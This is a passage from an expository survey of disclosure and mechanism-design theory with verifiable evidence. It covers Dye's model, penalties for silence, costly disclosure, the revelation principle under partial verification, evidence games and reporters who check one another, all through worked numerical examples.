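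Share prices offer some evidence that firms behave as Dye's model predicts. Lipman describes a version by Shin (2003) in which a manager learns at random times whether each of the firm's projects has succeeded. She announces each success as soon as she can prove it and never announces a failure. Her silence should therefore lower the share price, whereas it would have no effect if she had to announce everything she learned. A success announced late should raise the price more than one announced early, and investors should be more uncertain about the future when the price is low. Shin found that real share prices fit this pattern better than the one expected under compulsory disclosure.

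Being able to hide bad news also affects what reporters do before they have any news. In an example from Lipman's work with Ben-Porath and Dekel, a manager who cares only about the short-run share price chooses between two projects. One is worth 4 for certain, and the other is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 3. Investors can't see her choice, and she later gets proof of the outcome with probability q.

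If investors expect the safe project, they value the firm at 4 when the manager shows no evidence. A manager who secretly gambles can then show proof of a 6 and hide proof of a 0, so she expects 4 + q instead of the 4 she would get from the safe project. Always choosing the safe project is therefore not an equilibrium. When proof arrives a quarter of the time, she always gambles in equilibrium, investors know it, and the firm is worth 3 on average instead of 4. Lipman and his colleagues prove that, except in one degenerate case, this kind of distortion can reduce the firm's value by at most half of what it could have been.

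### What a charge on silence does

In Dye's model, some suppliers still withhold evidence despite the judge's inference, so we might charge suppliers for staying silent. Suppose half of them have reports, as before, and every silent supplier pays a charge s. A supplier with a report now hides it only if its quality is below the value of silence minus s. Solving the same equation with this charge gives the following results.

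| Charge on silence | Share of reports that suppliers hide | Judge's estimate of a silent supplier's quality | What a silent supplier keeps after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

With a charge of 0.5 for silence, every supplier that has a report shows it. Only suppliers without a report are then silent, so the judge correctly estimates their average quality at 0.5, and the charge leaves these honest suppliers with nothing. A smaller charge lets them keep more, but more reports stay hidden. With this spread of qualities, the share of reports hidden equals the amount silent suppliers keep. If they keep 0.19, the worst 19% of reports stay hidden, because a supplier shows its report only if doing so leaves it with more than silence would.

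Full disclosure requires a charge of 0.5, however common reports are. When 99% of suppliers have a report, only 1% pay the charge, and the judge may find this acceptable. When 10% have one, the charge leaves 90 honest suppliers in 100 with nothing in order to get reports from the other ten. If suppliers have an alternative worth more than 0, those without reports will leave.

The protocol could instead fine only suppliers caught hiding a report. Suppose the judge searches some silent suppliers' files, never accuses anyone wrongly, and sends the fine to a third party. A supplier hiding a report then weighs the expected fine as it weighed the charge before. An expected fine of 0.5 is again enough to get every report disclosed, but suppliers without one now keep the full 0.5. If the judge finds one hidden report in ten, the fine must be 5 to give that expected value. This is much fairer than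 charging silence, but the judge has to find hidden documents, which is usually harder than checking disclosed ones.

Knowing that a report exists can help a judge who never sees it. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information, but not what it is. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the firm withholds. A judge could therefore require laboratories to register each test before running it, so that a missing result would count against the supplier.

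The effect of a fine also depends on how it varies with the offence and who receives it. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, considers sellers who must compensate buyers if an investigation shows that they withheld information. The damages are proportional to the buyer's overpayment, which is the difference between what he paid and what he would have paid had he known the information. Dye finds that, over a wide range, larger damages make sellers disclose less often.

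Suppose an investigation catches half of the sellers who withhold reports, and those caught keep the original price but pay damages equal to the overpayment. A seller who would gain 0.2 by hiding a report expects to pay 0.1 in damages, so it still hides the report. Expected damages are half the gain whatever its size, so they don't change any seller's choice at a given price. But they raise the price a silent seller gets, because buyers will pay more when they might be compensated. In our example, the value of silence rises from 0.41 to 0.45, and sellers hide a larger share of reports.

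This result depends on expected damages being smaller than the overpayment. If they are larger, and a seller who hid good news owes nothing, every seller with a report does better by showing it. Actual damages may seldom be that large. Dye notes that investors who sue over withheld information usually recover some money, but far less than they lost.

### Evidence that is costly to show

Even when every reporter has evidence, showing it may be expensive. She may have to pay an auditor, or reveal something useful to her competitors. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, which Smith sets out in a simplified form, disclosure costs a fixed amount c. A reporter discloses only if her quality is at least T, where

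T − c = the average quality of reporters below T.

If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of silent suppliers is T/2, so T = 2c. If showing a report costs 0.1, the worst 20% of suppliers stay silent and the judge values each of their batches at 0.1, their average quality. If it costs 0.5 or more, no supplier discloses.

The other 80% of suppliers each spend 0.1 to prove their quality. Since the judge pays an average of 0.5 whether or not they disclose, the suppliers as a group would be better off if they could all commit to never disclosing. Each good supplier discloses only to avoid the low price the judge pays silent suppliers, and that price is low because other good suppliers disclose.

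When checks make mistakes, the penalty L also acts as a disclosure cost. If a genuine report fails the check 5% of the time and L is 2, showing a report costs 0.1 on average, before counting any lost payment, and at least the worst fifth of suppliers stay silent. Charging suppliers 0.1 for staying silent would cancel a disclosure cost of 0.1, and because every supplier here has a report, none would pay the charge.

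Judges who see only silence may struggle to tell whether it comes from a lack of evidence or from the cost of disclosing it. Smith suggests asking whether the firm must already have the information. Firms redact contracts they must file with regulators, and managers on conference calls refuse to give sums, places and dates. They clearly know what they are leaving out, so the cost of disclosure better explains their silence. Drug trials fit Dye's model better, because results arrive at times that investors can't predict.

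When disclosure is costly because of competition, the cost may depend on the news. A firm that reports strong demand for a product attracts rivals, while one that reports its own breakthrough may deter them. Smith cites a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which a firm may disclose only middling news, because very good news would provoke a harmful response from someone else. In that case, the judge would be wrong to assume that a silent firm has bad news.

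Neither model explains why managers announce bad news as often as they do. Smith reports that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) could not account for the frequency of bad-news forecasts with the standard models. Managers may fear lawsuits over late disclosure, or want a reputation for being open, and these concerns act much like a penalty for silence. The models leave them out by assuming that managers care only about today's share price.

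### Room for only one piece of evidence

A reporter may be able to show only some of her evidence. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study how much choice she should have over what to show. In Lipman's version, a product has several attributes, each either high or low, and its value is the number of high ones. The seller can choose which attribute to prove, but has time to prove only one.

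Suppose there are ten attributes, each equally likely to be high or low. In one equilibrium, the seller picks one of the high attributes at random and shows it. This proves only that she has at least one, which is true of all but one seller in 1,024. The evidence is genuine and the buyer interprets it correctly, but his estimate of the value rises only from 5 to 5.005.

In another equilibrium, everyone expects the seller to show the first high attribute on a known list. If she shows the first attribute, the buyer estimates the value at 5.5. If she shows the second, he infers that the first is low and estimates 5, and if she shows the third, he estimates 4.5. She can't gain by skipping ahead, because a later attribute always brings a lower price. The buyer learns far more even though he sees the same amount of evidence.

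But the buyer and seller might not settle on this equilibrium. If they would otherwise end up with the random choice, requiring the seller to show the first attribute, high or low, is an improvement, because the buyer's estimate is then 5.5 or 4.5 instead of almost always 5.005. Fishman and Hagerty likewise find that limiting the seller's choice can make disclosure more informative. A judge with little time may do better to say which document it wants than to ask the reporter for her best one.

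### When the judge can only accept or reject

Unravelling starts because the best reporter gains by separating herself from the rest. She may gain nothing if the judge can only accept or reject. Suppose quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, every supplier can prove its quality for free, and the judge wants to accept only batches of at least 0.4. If every supplier stays silent, the average quality is 0.5, so the judge accepts every batch. A supplier with a perfect batch then gains nothing by proving its quality, because the judge already accepts the batch.

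Lipman points out that this silent equilibrium exists alongside another, in which every supplier proves its quality and the judge rejects any batch below the required standard. The judge much prefers the second, because in the first it accepts 40 unsuitable batches in every 100. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the judge assumes about suppliers who stay silent. A judge who can fix its rule in advance could refuse them.

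If suppliers can show either their exact quality or nothing, even a tiny charge on silence removes the silent equilibrium. A supplier with quality above 0.4 would rather prove it than pay the charge, so only those below 0.4 can stay silent, and the judge rejects them. A tiny charge is enough because it only has to give good suppliers a reason to show their quality, whereas in Dye's model it has to outweigh what bad suppliers gain by hiding among those with no evidence.

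Raising the bar above the average does not solve the problem if suppliers can choose how precise their evidence is. Suppose the judge wants a quality of at least 0.6. If no supplier gave evidence, the judge would reject them all, because their average quality is 0.5. But every supplier with a quality of 0.2 or more could prove only that its quality is at least 0.2. These suppliers average exactly 0.6, so accepting them all is a best response for the judge. It then accepts 80 batches in 100, although only 40 of them meet the bar, and does no better on average than if it rejected everything.

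None of these suppliers has lied, and each has supported its claim, so a check for support would pass them all. A sceptical judge would treat "at least 0.2" as 0.2 and reject it, so suppliers above the bar would have to prove that they are above it.

In the protocol for safety claims, a supplier who makes no claim gets 0, so the judge already treats complete silence as a reason not to accept. But suppliers who do make a claim can still withhold evidence in equilibrium. If the judge accepts any batch with one good certificate, no supplier has a reason to show a second test, even an excellent one. The supplier with the contamination report can then hide it without standing out, because the others also show only one document.

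### Do people distrust silence enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game that met the other conditions for it. The sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to the receiver or withheld it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more from higher guesses, and receivers earned more from accurate ones. Jin and colleagues ran the game for 45 rounds and asked participants what they expected the other side to do.

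In theory, senders with any number above 1 should show it, and receivers should guess 1 when they see nothing. A sender with a 2 does better by hiding it only if receivers' guesses after silence are worth more to her than a guess of 2. If the numbers are equally likely and senders hide both 1s and 2s, a silent sender's number averages 1.5, so receivers would have to guess noticeably too high for her to benefit from hiding a 2.

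Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders therefore seem to have withheld numbers because they benefited from it, not because they misunderstood the game. Receivers also acted on their stated beliefs, but many of those beliefs were not sceptical enough unless the receivers got repeated feedback.

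A judge who never learns what a silent reporter was hiding gets no such feedback, and a few trusting judges are enough to stop unravelling. Suppose again that all suppliers have reports and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of judges ignore silence and value a silent supplier at 0.5, while the rest make the correct inference. A supplier that doesn't know which kind of judge it will face expects 0.2 from silence, so the worst 20% of suppliers hide their reports. If half of judges are trusting, the worst third do. The careful judges still value silent suppliers correctly on average, but they see fewer reports because some judges are trusting.

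People may also be less sceptical of silence when it hides bad news about themselves. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) had participants play disclosure games in which the hidden fact was either neutral or relevant to the receiver's self-image. Compared with the neutral games, receivers were significantly less sceptical of silence when scepticism meant thinking worse of themselves, but no more sceptical when it meant thinking better of themselves. Practice with neutral cases might therefore not be enough to make a judge suspicious of silence when suspicion would lead to an unwelcome conclusion.

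Making the reporter's omissions more visible to the judge may help. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* builds on the experiment by Jin and colleagues by giving the sender several attributes to show or hide. The idea is that a receiver who sees only some of the attributes may find it easier to ask why the others are missing. A protocol could similarly give the supplier a form with a space for each standard test, so that the judge can see any space left blank.

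Scepticism also does little good if the judge can't understand the evidence. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) study a market in which only some customers can understand what a firm discloses. If too few can, firms may disclose nothing voluntarily, because good evidence wouldn't win them enough customers. Compulsory disclosure then helps at least some customers, and it may help the firms too. The case for requiring disclosure is therefore strongest when the information is hard to understand.

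## Can a rule announced in advance always make the truth the best report?

A judge who can commit to a rule has many to choose from besides a fixed penalty for unsupported claims. It could pay different amounts for different documents, or ask each reporter for a different kind of proof. Only some of these rules make the truth a best response. A judge who cares only about its own decisions loses nothing by insisting on such a rule when reporters have no evidence to present, but it sometimes loses something when they do.

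### The revelation principle

The revelation principle covers reports made in words alone. If some rule leads to a certain outcome when the reporter plays a best response, the judge can get the same outcome from a rule that asks the reporter for her type and makes telling the truth a best response.

To see why, suppose that under the original rule a reporter of type t does best to send the message m(t). The judge can instead ask for her type and, if she says t, do whatever it would have done after m(t). If she says t′, she gets the outcome of m(t′), which she could have had under the original rule and which was no better for her than the outcome of m(t). She therefore does at least as well by reporting her type truthfully as by lying.

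The argument assumes that a reporter of type t could have sent m(t′). This is true of cheap talk. But if m(t′) includes a document she doesn't have, she could not have sent it under the original rule, even though she can still say "t′" under the new one.

### Exaggerating by one grade

Green and Laffont (1986) first showed that the principle can fail, in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their example, which has three types. Type 1 can report 1 or 2, type 2 can report 2 or 3, and type 3 can report only 3. All three want a reward, but the judge wants to give it only to types 2 and 3.

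We can think of these as suppliers with ordinary, good and excellent batches. Each supplier reports its grade by showing a laboratory certificate. It can get a certificate one grade too high, but not two, by choosing its samples carefully.

| Rule | Ordinary batch (type 1) | Good batch (type 2) | Excellent batch (type 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward reports of 2 and 3 | Reports 2, gets the reward | Reports 2 or 3, gets the reward | Reports 3, gets the reward |
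| Reward only reports of 3 | Reports 1 or 2, gets nothing | Reports 3, gets the reward | Reports 3, gets the reward |

Rewarding only reports of 3 gives the judge the outcome it wants, but the supplier with a good batch has to misreport to get its reward. No truthful rule achieves this outcome, because it would have to reward the report of 2 that an honest type 2 sends, and type 1 would then report 2 as well. A penalty for false certificates doesn't help, because the judge can't detect an exaggeration of one grade.

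Under the rule that works, a supplier with a good batch gets nothing if it insists on an accurate certificate, just like a supplier with an ordinary batch.

Green and Laffont identified the condition that rules such cases out, which they call the nested range condition. If type t can report t′, then t must also be able to report anything that t′ can:

if t′ ∈ M(t), then M(t′) ⊆ M(t).

The example violates it because type 1 can report 2 and type 2 can report 3, but type 1 cannot report 3. When the condition holds, the argument for the revelation principle works again, since a reporter who can claim to be t′ could also have sent whatever t′ used to send. When it fails, for some payoffs no truthful rule can match the best untruthful one.

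The nested range condition can hold even when the judge cannot get what it wants. Suppose suppliers learn to exaggerate by two grades, so that type 1 can report 1, 2 or 3. The condition then holds, but only because type 1 can imitate every other type, and no rule of any kind can deny type 1 the reward without also denying it to the others. If the judge instead learns to detect ordinary batches with "good" certificates, type 1 can report only 1. The condition again holds, and the judge can reward reports of 2 and 3 while every type reports truthfully.

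Many real checks probably violate the condition, because they catch big lies and miss small ones. A series of small lies can then connect two types even though a single lie from one to the other would be caught. In *Implementation with partial verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that the condition may be too restrictive, and study what a judge can achieve without insisting on truthful reports. They find that partial checks can allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller when it would otherwise be impossible.

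### Asking for a claim and a proof

In the example, the certificate is both the supplier's statement about its batch and its proof. Strausz shows that truthful reporting becomes possible again if the judge separates the two. Each supplier first states its grade in words. If it says "good" or "excellent", it must then show a certificate marked "excellent". A supplier with a good batch can truthfully say so and show the required certificate, while a supplier with an ordinary batch can make the same claim but can't get the certificate.

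The further check therefore has to reveal something that type 2 has and type 1 lacks, but it doesn't have to reveal the exact grade. In this example, the certificate overstates the quality of a good batch, and the judge accepts it only because no ordinary batch could have one. The supplier's claim is true and adequately supported, although the certificate, taken literally, is false.

Strausz proves that the revelation principle holds for any kind of evidence if the rule specifies both the outcome and the evidence that each type must show. This works only if the judge can stop reporters from showing something else. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* shows why with an example adapted from Bull and Watson (2002). A company wants to send its French speakers to Berlin and its German speakers to Paris, but each group would rather go to the other city. Every employee has a diploma in her language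 and a passport. The company could sort them by their diplomas, but it must also decide what to do with an employee who shows only her passport. If it sends her to Paris, the French speakers will show their passports, and if it sends her to Berlin, the German speakers will.

The company can solve this by dismissing anyone who doesn't show a diploma. Strausz calls an option like this a "bad outcome", meaning one that can punish a reporter of any type. A judge who can reject claims and charge a penalty L usually has one. Lipman points out that if the judge can punish anyone whose evidence doesn't match their claim, the judge only has to deter reporters from imitating types whose full evidence they could show. Each type must do at least as well by telling the truth as by any such imitation.

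### Showing everything at once

A truthful rule is much easier to design if reporters can show all their evidence. Bull and Watson call evidence normal if each type can send one message that proves as much as all her evidence together. Formally, each type t has a message that another type t′ can send only if t′ can also send every other message available to t. Evidence is normal if reporters can hand over any combination of their documents, since they can then hand over all of them.

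With normal evidence, the judge can always give the instruction "state your type and show everything you have", whatever outcome it wants. Bull and Watson prove that any outcome a rule can achieve can also be achieved with truthful statements and full evidence. Full evidence helps because it leaves the fewest types who could have shown the same evidence.

Time limits can break normality, as with the pianist who plays both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. The judge then has to choose its request to suit its purpose, asking for a sonata if it wants to hire anyone who plays classical music, or for blues if it wants anyone who plays blues.

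Suppose the judge wants only pianists who play both styles. If each pianist can choose her piece, those who play only one style will choose that style and pass. The judge does better to ask each pianist which styles she plays and then name one of them at random for her to perform. A pianist who plays only one style but claims to play both will fail half the time, so she can't expect to gain from the lie if the penalty L is at least g. A pianist who plays both will always pass. With ten styles, a pianist who lacks only one would fail one time in ten, so L would need to be at least 9g.

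The judge has to hear the claims before it names the style. Otherwise, a classical pianist will claim to play both styles only when the judge has asked for classical music, and she will never be penalised.

According to Perez-Richet and Skreta's literature review, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a listener who hears a claim and then requests evidence for it, and found that the listener often benefits from choosing the request at random. Bull and Watson show that, when evidence isn't normal, a judge never needs a procedure with more than three stages. The reporters make private statements, the judge replies privately, and the reporters then show their evidence.

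### When false evidence has a price

Hard evidence amounts to an infinite penalty on any message that a reporter's type can't support. Strausz writes the payoffs this way because no reward can enable a reporter to show evidence she doesn't have. Perez-Richet and Skreta make the penalty for falsification finite, so what a reporter can show depends on how much the judge offers for it.

Suppose accurate certificates are free, but a supplier must spend 4 to get a certificate one grade too high and 12 to get one two grades too high. If the reward is 3, no supplier pays for a false certificate, so the judge can reward both "good" and "excellent" certificates and get truthful reports.

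If the reward is 10, suppliers with ordinary batches would pay 4 for a "good" certificate, so the judge has to reward only "excellent" ones. Suppliers with good batches then spend 4 on a false certificate and keep 6. If the reward is 15, even suppliers with ordinary batches will buy "excellent" certificates, so rewarding only those fails too.

This helps to explain why the best rule can involve falsified scores. With a reward of 10, the judge tolerates false certificates from suppliers with good batches because doing so keeps out suppliers with ordinary batches. Perez-Richet and Skreta treat submitting a score as an action with its own cost. The revelation principle still holds in a modified form, in which the reporter truthfully states her type in words and the judge then tells her which score to submit.

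The judge can also make lying more costly by asking for more evidence. If each false certificate costs 1 and the reward is 10, the judge could ask for 11 certificates from different laboratories. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a result by Deneckere and Severinov (2022) that asking for several signals when lying is costly greatly widens the range of outcomes a judge can achieve. The outcome can be nearly efficient even if each lie costs little.

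### When the judge gains nothing by committing

A judge whose checks are costly gains a lot from committing to them. Lipman notes that commitment helps in most mechanism design problems, but Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, identify a large class of problems where it adds nothing.

In their main example, a dean wants to pay each professor what he is worth, and each professor wants to earn as much as possible. Half of the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. A professor can hide evidence but can't invent it.

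If the dean sets salaries after seeing the evidence, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence stay silent, like those with no evidence, and the dean pays both groups 50, their average value.

Suppose the dean could announce the salaries in advance. To get professors to show their rejections, he would have to pay at least as much for a rejection as for silence. If he paid 50 for silence and 51 for a rejection, for instance, he would know which professors were worth 30, but he would have to pay them 51. If he lowered both salaries, he would underpay the professors without evidence by even more. His best option is to pay 50 in both cases, as he would without commitment.

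The same reasoning works more generally. A reporter hides evidence to pass as someone the judge values more highly. To stop her, the judge would have to pay her more than the person she is imitating, even though it values her less, so it does better to pay them both the same.

Hart and colleagues assume that the reporter can always show all her evidence and that the nested range condition holds. They also assume that every type wants the highest possible reward, and that the judge can choose any reward on a continuous scale. Whatever the judge believes about the reporter, they assume the judge has a single ideal reward and is worse off the further the chosen reward is from it in either direction. If any of these assumptions fails, commitment can become valuable.

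Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to silence. In American criminal trials, the judge and jury may not treat a defendant's refusal to provide information as a sign of guilt. They argue that a court gains nothing by binding itself to this rule. In the salary example, a dean who promised to draw no conclusion from silence would pay 60 instead of 50 to everyone who showed no evidence. This would be the correct salary for professors who had no evidence, but it would overpay those hiding a rejection by 30, and the dean's average squared error would rise from 150 to 225. However, the model leaves out police pressure and the risk that a court will misread evidence, which are among the usual reasons for having the right.

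Commitment can also be unnecessary when several reporters compete. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms With Evidence*, prove this for a class of such problems. In one example, a dean has one job to give to a department. Every department wants the job and has private information about the person it would hire. As in the rest of the class, the dean does as well by deciding after he sees the evidence as by committing to a rule. He also gains nothing by randomising, and he can make honesty robust to what the departments know about one another without getting a worse outcome.

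### Which equilibrium will they play?

Hart and colleagues do not claim that every equilibrium is as good for the judge as commitment. Suppose one in five of the professors with an accepted paper also has a rejected one. These professors are worth 42, and those with only an acceptance are worth 102, so the average is still 90. There is now an equilibrium in which nobody shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 60. A professor with an acceptance keeps quiet because he expects the dean to suspect he is hiding a rejection. This equilibrium requires the dean to believe that at least 70% of the professors who would show only an acceptance are hiding a rejection.

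To rule out such equilibria, Hart and colleagues assume that reporters lean slightly towards the truth. A reporter who would get the same reward for showing all her evidence as for showing part of it shows all of it. They also assume that if the judge sees evidence it didn't expect anyone to show, it concludes that the reporter has nothing else. The dean would then pay 102 for an acceptance, so professors with one would show it, and the equilibrium at 60 would no longer hold. Hart and colleagues justify both assumptions by imagining a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth and a tiny chance of telling it by accident. They prove that every truth-leaning equilibrium gives the same outcome as the judge's best announced rule.

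*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome in all but exceptional cases. It rules out any equilibrium that a group of types could profitably abandon together, instead of assuming a preference for the truth.

Truth-leaning can fail when the judge has only a few possible actions. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives the example of a manufacturer that wants the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an aircraft design. The design is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of a fault two-thirds of the time. The FAA gains 1 by approving a good design, loses 2 by approving a bad one and gets 0 from rejecting either, so it approves a design only if it is at least two-thirds sure the design is good.

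Suppose manufacturers always reveal faults. Designs without reported faults are then good three-quarters of the time, so the FAA approves them, and a manufacturer with a fault does better to hide it. If manufacturers always hide faults, only half of the designs without reported faults are good, and the FAA rejects them all. A manufacturer with a fault then gets 0 whether or not it reveals the fault, so under truth-leaning it must reveal it, which returns us to the first case. In every equilibrium of the game, manufacturers hide at least a quarter of their faults and the FAA approves nothing, but none of these equilibria is truth-leaning.

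Jiang considers two ways to repair the idea. If manufacturers get a tiny bonus for revealing faults, they hide a quarter of them. If they are instead slightly unsure how strict the FAA is, they hide every fault, because staying silent always has a small chance of working.

The FAA gets 0 either way and could not do better by announcing a rule, so the failure matters more for predicting what manufacturers will do than for assessing the value of commitment. But a judge with two possible actions can still gain from commitment if every supplier would otherwise stay silent and be accepted.

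### Reporters who dislike hiding evidence

In an article also called *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay tested experimentally whether commitment has no value. One participant had evidence about the quality of her work and could disclose all, some or none of it. A second participant chose her reward and wanted it to match her true performance. Some of the participants who chose rewards could commit in advance to a reward for each possible disclosure, including no disclosure.

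In theory, commitment should have made no difference, but it raised the overall reward of the participants with evidence and helped the people paying them judge their performance more accurately. Osun and Ozbay show that aversion to lying can explain the result, because people who dislike lying may reveal bad evidence even if it lowers their reward.

The dean example shows how this makes commitment valuable. Suppose professors would give up as much as 10 in salary to avoid hiding a rejection. Without commitment, the dean pays 30 to anyone who shows a rejection and 50 for silence. Hiding a rejection raises a professor's salary by 20, so professors still hide it. With commitment, the dean can announce that he will pay 43 for a rejection and 53 for silence. The difference is then 10, so professors reveal their rejections, and the dean's average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. He has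 to commit because, once he sees a rejection, he would rather pay 30.

The dislike of hiding evidence works like a small penalty that nobody has to enforce. How much a judge can rely on it depends on who is reporting. It may be weaker in a company whose lawyers decide what to disclose than in a participant in an experiment.

The wording of the rule may matter too. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) compares a rule that asks workers to state their types with one that gives them the same choices under neutral labels. The payoffs are identical, but under neutral labels no choice is a lie, so a dislike of lying no longer encourages workers to choose truthfully. Similarly, a judge could ask each supplier whether any other laboratory has tested its batch. A supplier hiding a contamination report would then have to lie rather than just omit it. Its answer would also be a claim, which the judge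 could check and penalise.

### When to ask for evidence

Evidence can go out of date, so a judge may also need to decide when to ask for more. In *When to Request Evidence?*, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026) study this problem with liver transplants in mind. American transplant centres must regularly report the test results that determine each patient's priority, and may report new results before the next deadline. In records that Gordon and others (2021) analysed, centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority, but tended to wait until the deadline to report changes that lowered it.

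In Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's model, the judge makes one decision after two periods, and the facts may change between them. Tests are costly for both sides, but the reporter sometimes learns the facts without a test. If she had no reason to hide anything, whether the judge asked for a second test would not depend on the first result. Because she does have a reason, the judge's best rule may be to ask for a second test only if the first result was in her favour.

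We can see why with a supplier whose product is either safe or unsafe and has an 80% chance of staying the same from one month to the next. Suppose the supplier learns about a change half the time without a test, and tests cost too much for it to run unasked. If last month's report was good and the judge doesn't ask for another, the supplier stays silent whatever it has learned. The judge accepts the product and is wrong 20% of the time. If last month's report was bad, the judge rejects the product unless the supplier shows that it is now safe. The supplier will do so if it can, so the judge is wrong only 10% of the time. A new test is therefore worth twice as much after a good report. If a test costs the judge between 10% and 20% of the value of a correct decision, the judge should ask for one only after a good report.

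The American rules for liver patients follow a similar pattern. The sickest patients, who have the highest priority, need new results every seven days, while other groups need them every month, every three months or once a year. Doctors may also expect the sickest patients' condition to change faster, so the schedule isn't necessarily a response to strategic reporting.

Voluntary updates cause difficulties when tests cost the reporter little. A supplier that can test its product for free will test whenever a good result might help and discard the bad ones. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that if tests are free for the reporter, a judge that doesn't ask for a test in some period must also ignore any result the reporter volunteers in that period. If tests are cheap for both sides, the judge can use the same testing schedule as it would with an honest reporter. If tests are expensive for both,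 the judge never asks for them, but it has to decide differently than it otherwise would so that the reporter has no reason to run tests of her own.

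## Can several reporters keep one another honest?

A judge who faces a single reporter has to do all the checking. When there are several reporters, a rival may already know that a claim is false and have a reason to expose it. Rivals can therefore do some of the judge's checking and reduce the penalties needed. How well this works depends on who has evidence, who speaks first and whether the reporters can make deals with one another.

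### Two lawyers and one piece of evidence

Lipman describes an example based on his work with Seppi (1995). Two lawyers know the true damages in a case, but the judge does not. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a large award and has no evidence. The defendant's lawyer wants a small award and can disprove any incorrect figure, but he has time to disprove only one.

The plaintiff's lawyer speaks first and names a figure. The defendant's lawyer may then disprove a figure and name his own. The judge awards the plaintiff's figure unless the defendant's lawyer has disproved it, in which case the judge awards the defendant's figure.

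Suppose the true damages are 50. If the plaintiff's lawyer asks for 80, her opponent disproves it and claims 0, which the judge awards. If she asks for 30, she gets at most 30. If she asks for 50, her opponent cannot disprove it and she gets 50, so telling the truth is her best response. The judge doesn't need to know what the lawyers want or what range the damages could fall in.

A judge who accepted only documented claims would reject the claim of 50, which has no document behind it. Here a claim stands unless a rival disproves it, which protects true claims that lack documents, such as the one about the safe but uncertified batch. The rule works only if the rival is able and willing to disprove every false claim. If the defendant's lawyer also preferred a large award, he would let the claim of 80 stand.

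The defendant's lawyer also has to speak second. If both lawyers spoke at the same time, he would have to guess which figure to disprove. Suppose damages are whole numbers up to 100 and the plaintiff's lawyer picks at random from 91 to 100. He would disprove her figure at most one time in ten, and under the same rule she would win about 86 on average. Lipman notes that the judge cannot reliably learn the truth if the lawyers move simultaneously. The order would not matter if the defendant's lawyer could disprove every false figure at once.

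Reporters on the same side may have less reason to expose anything. Lipman also describes work by Onuchic and Ramos (2023) on teams that decide together whether to disclose. Suppose two partners hold a report that shows the quality of each partner's work, and each wants the judge to think well of her own. If either partner can release the report alone, unravelling works as it does with one reporter. If both must agree and the judge can't see who objected, a partner with poor results can block the report, and the judge may think the other partner blocked it.

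If the two qualities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the judge values each partner at 0.38 when no report is released. The partners then release the report only when both qualities are above 0.38, which happens 38% of the time. A partner with a quality of 0.9 is valued at only 0.38 if her colleague's quality is 0.3, because her colleague blocks the report. Letting either partner release the report also gives them the best incentive to work hard if each one's effort improves only her own results. If it improves only her colleague's, requiring agreement is better, because each partner then works to give her colleague results worth releasing.

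### When every reporter knows the truth

A judge with several informed reporters could ask them all what is true and fine them heavily if they disagree. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium, but so is any lie they all tell, as in Whitmeyer's game with two reporters. In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) design a rule that leads to the truth in every equilibrium, including those in which reporters randomise. The judge needs to know only a limit on how much the decision is worth to the reporters, not their preferences.

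The rule can secure any set of outcomes that meets the measurability condition from Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012). This requires that if the judge wants different outcomes in two states, at least one reporter has different evidence available in each. If the reporters' evidence and preferences are the same in both states, no rule could secure different outcomes, because the reporters would face the same choices in each.

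In the paper's example, a government must decide on a building project that threatens the environment. It wants to approve the project if the threat is low, shrink it if medium and scrap it if high. A construction firm always wants the full project, and an environmental organisation always wants to scrap it. If the threat is medium, the firm has a survey that rules out "low" and the organisation has no evidence. If the threat is high, both the firm and the organisation can prove it. The government can therefore tell all three threat levels apart.

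Each reporter names a state and shows evidence, and the government follows the firm's claim. We choose the unit of money so that neither reporter would pay as much as one unit to change the decision. With two reporters, the payments are as follows.

| What triggers the payment | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's evidence disproves a reporter's claim | The reporter pays the rival | 5 |
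| Someone fails to show all the evidence they would have if a reporter's claim were true | The reporter who made the claim | 2 |
| The two claims imply different evidence for a reporter | That reporter | 1 |
| Any claim lacks this full support | Each reporter | The share of states her evidence leaves open |

Suppose the threat is medium, but both reporters say "low" and the firm hides its survey. Their reports match, so neither pays anything. But the firm can gain 5 from the organisation by showing the survey, even if the firm still says "low" itself, so the organisation won't say "low".

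Nobody can disprove the claim that the threat is "high", but nobody can fully support it either, so the organisation receives a penalty of 2 for making it. The claim also triggers the small penalty in the last row, which gives the firm a reason to show its survey. Once the firm does so, "medium" has full support, and the organisation can avoid the penalty of 2 by reporting that instead. If the firm didn't show its survey, the truth might lack support too, and the organisation would gain nothing by switching to it.

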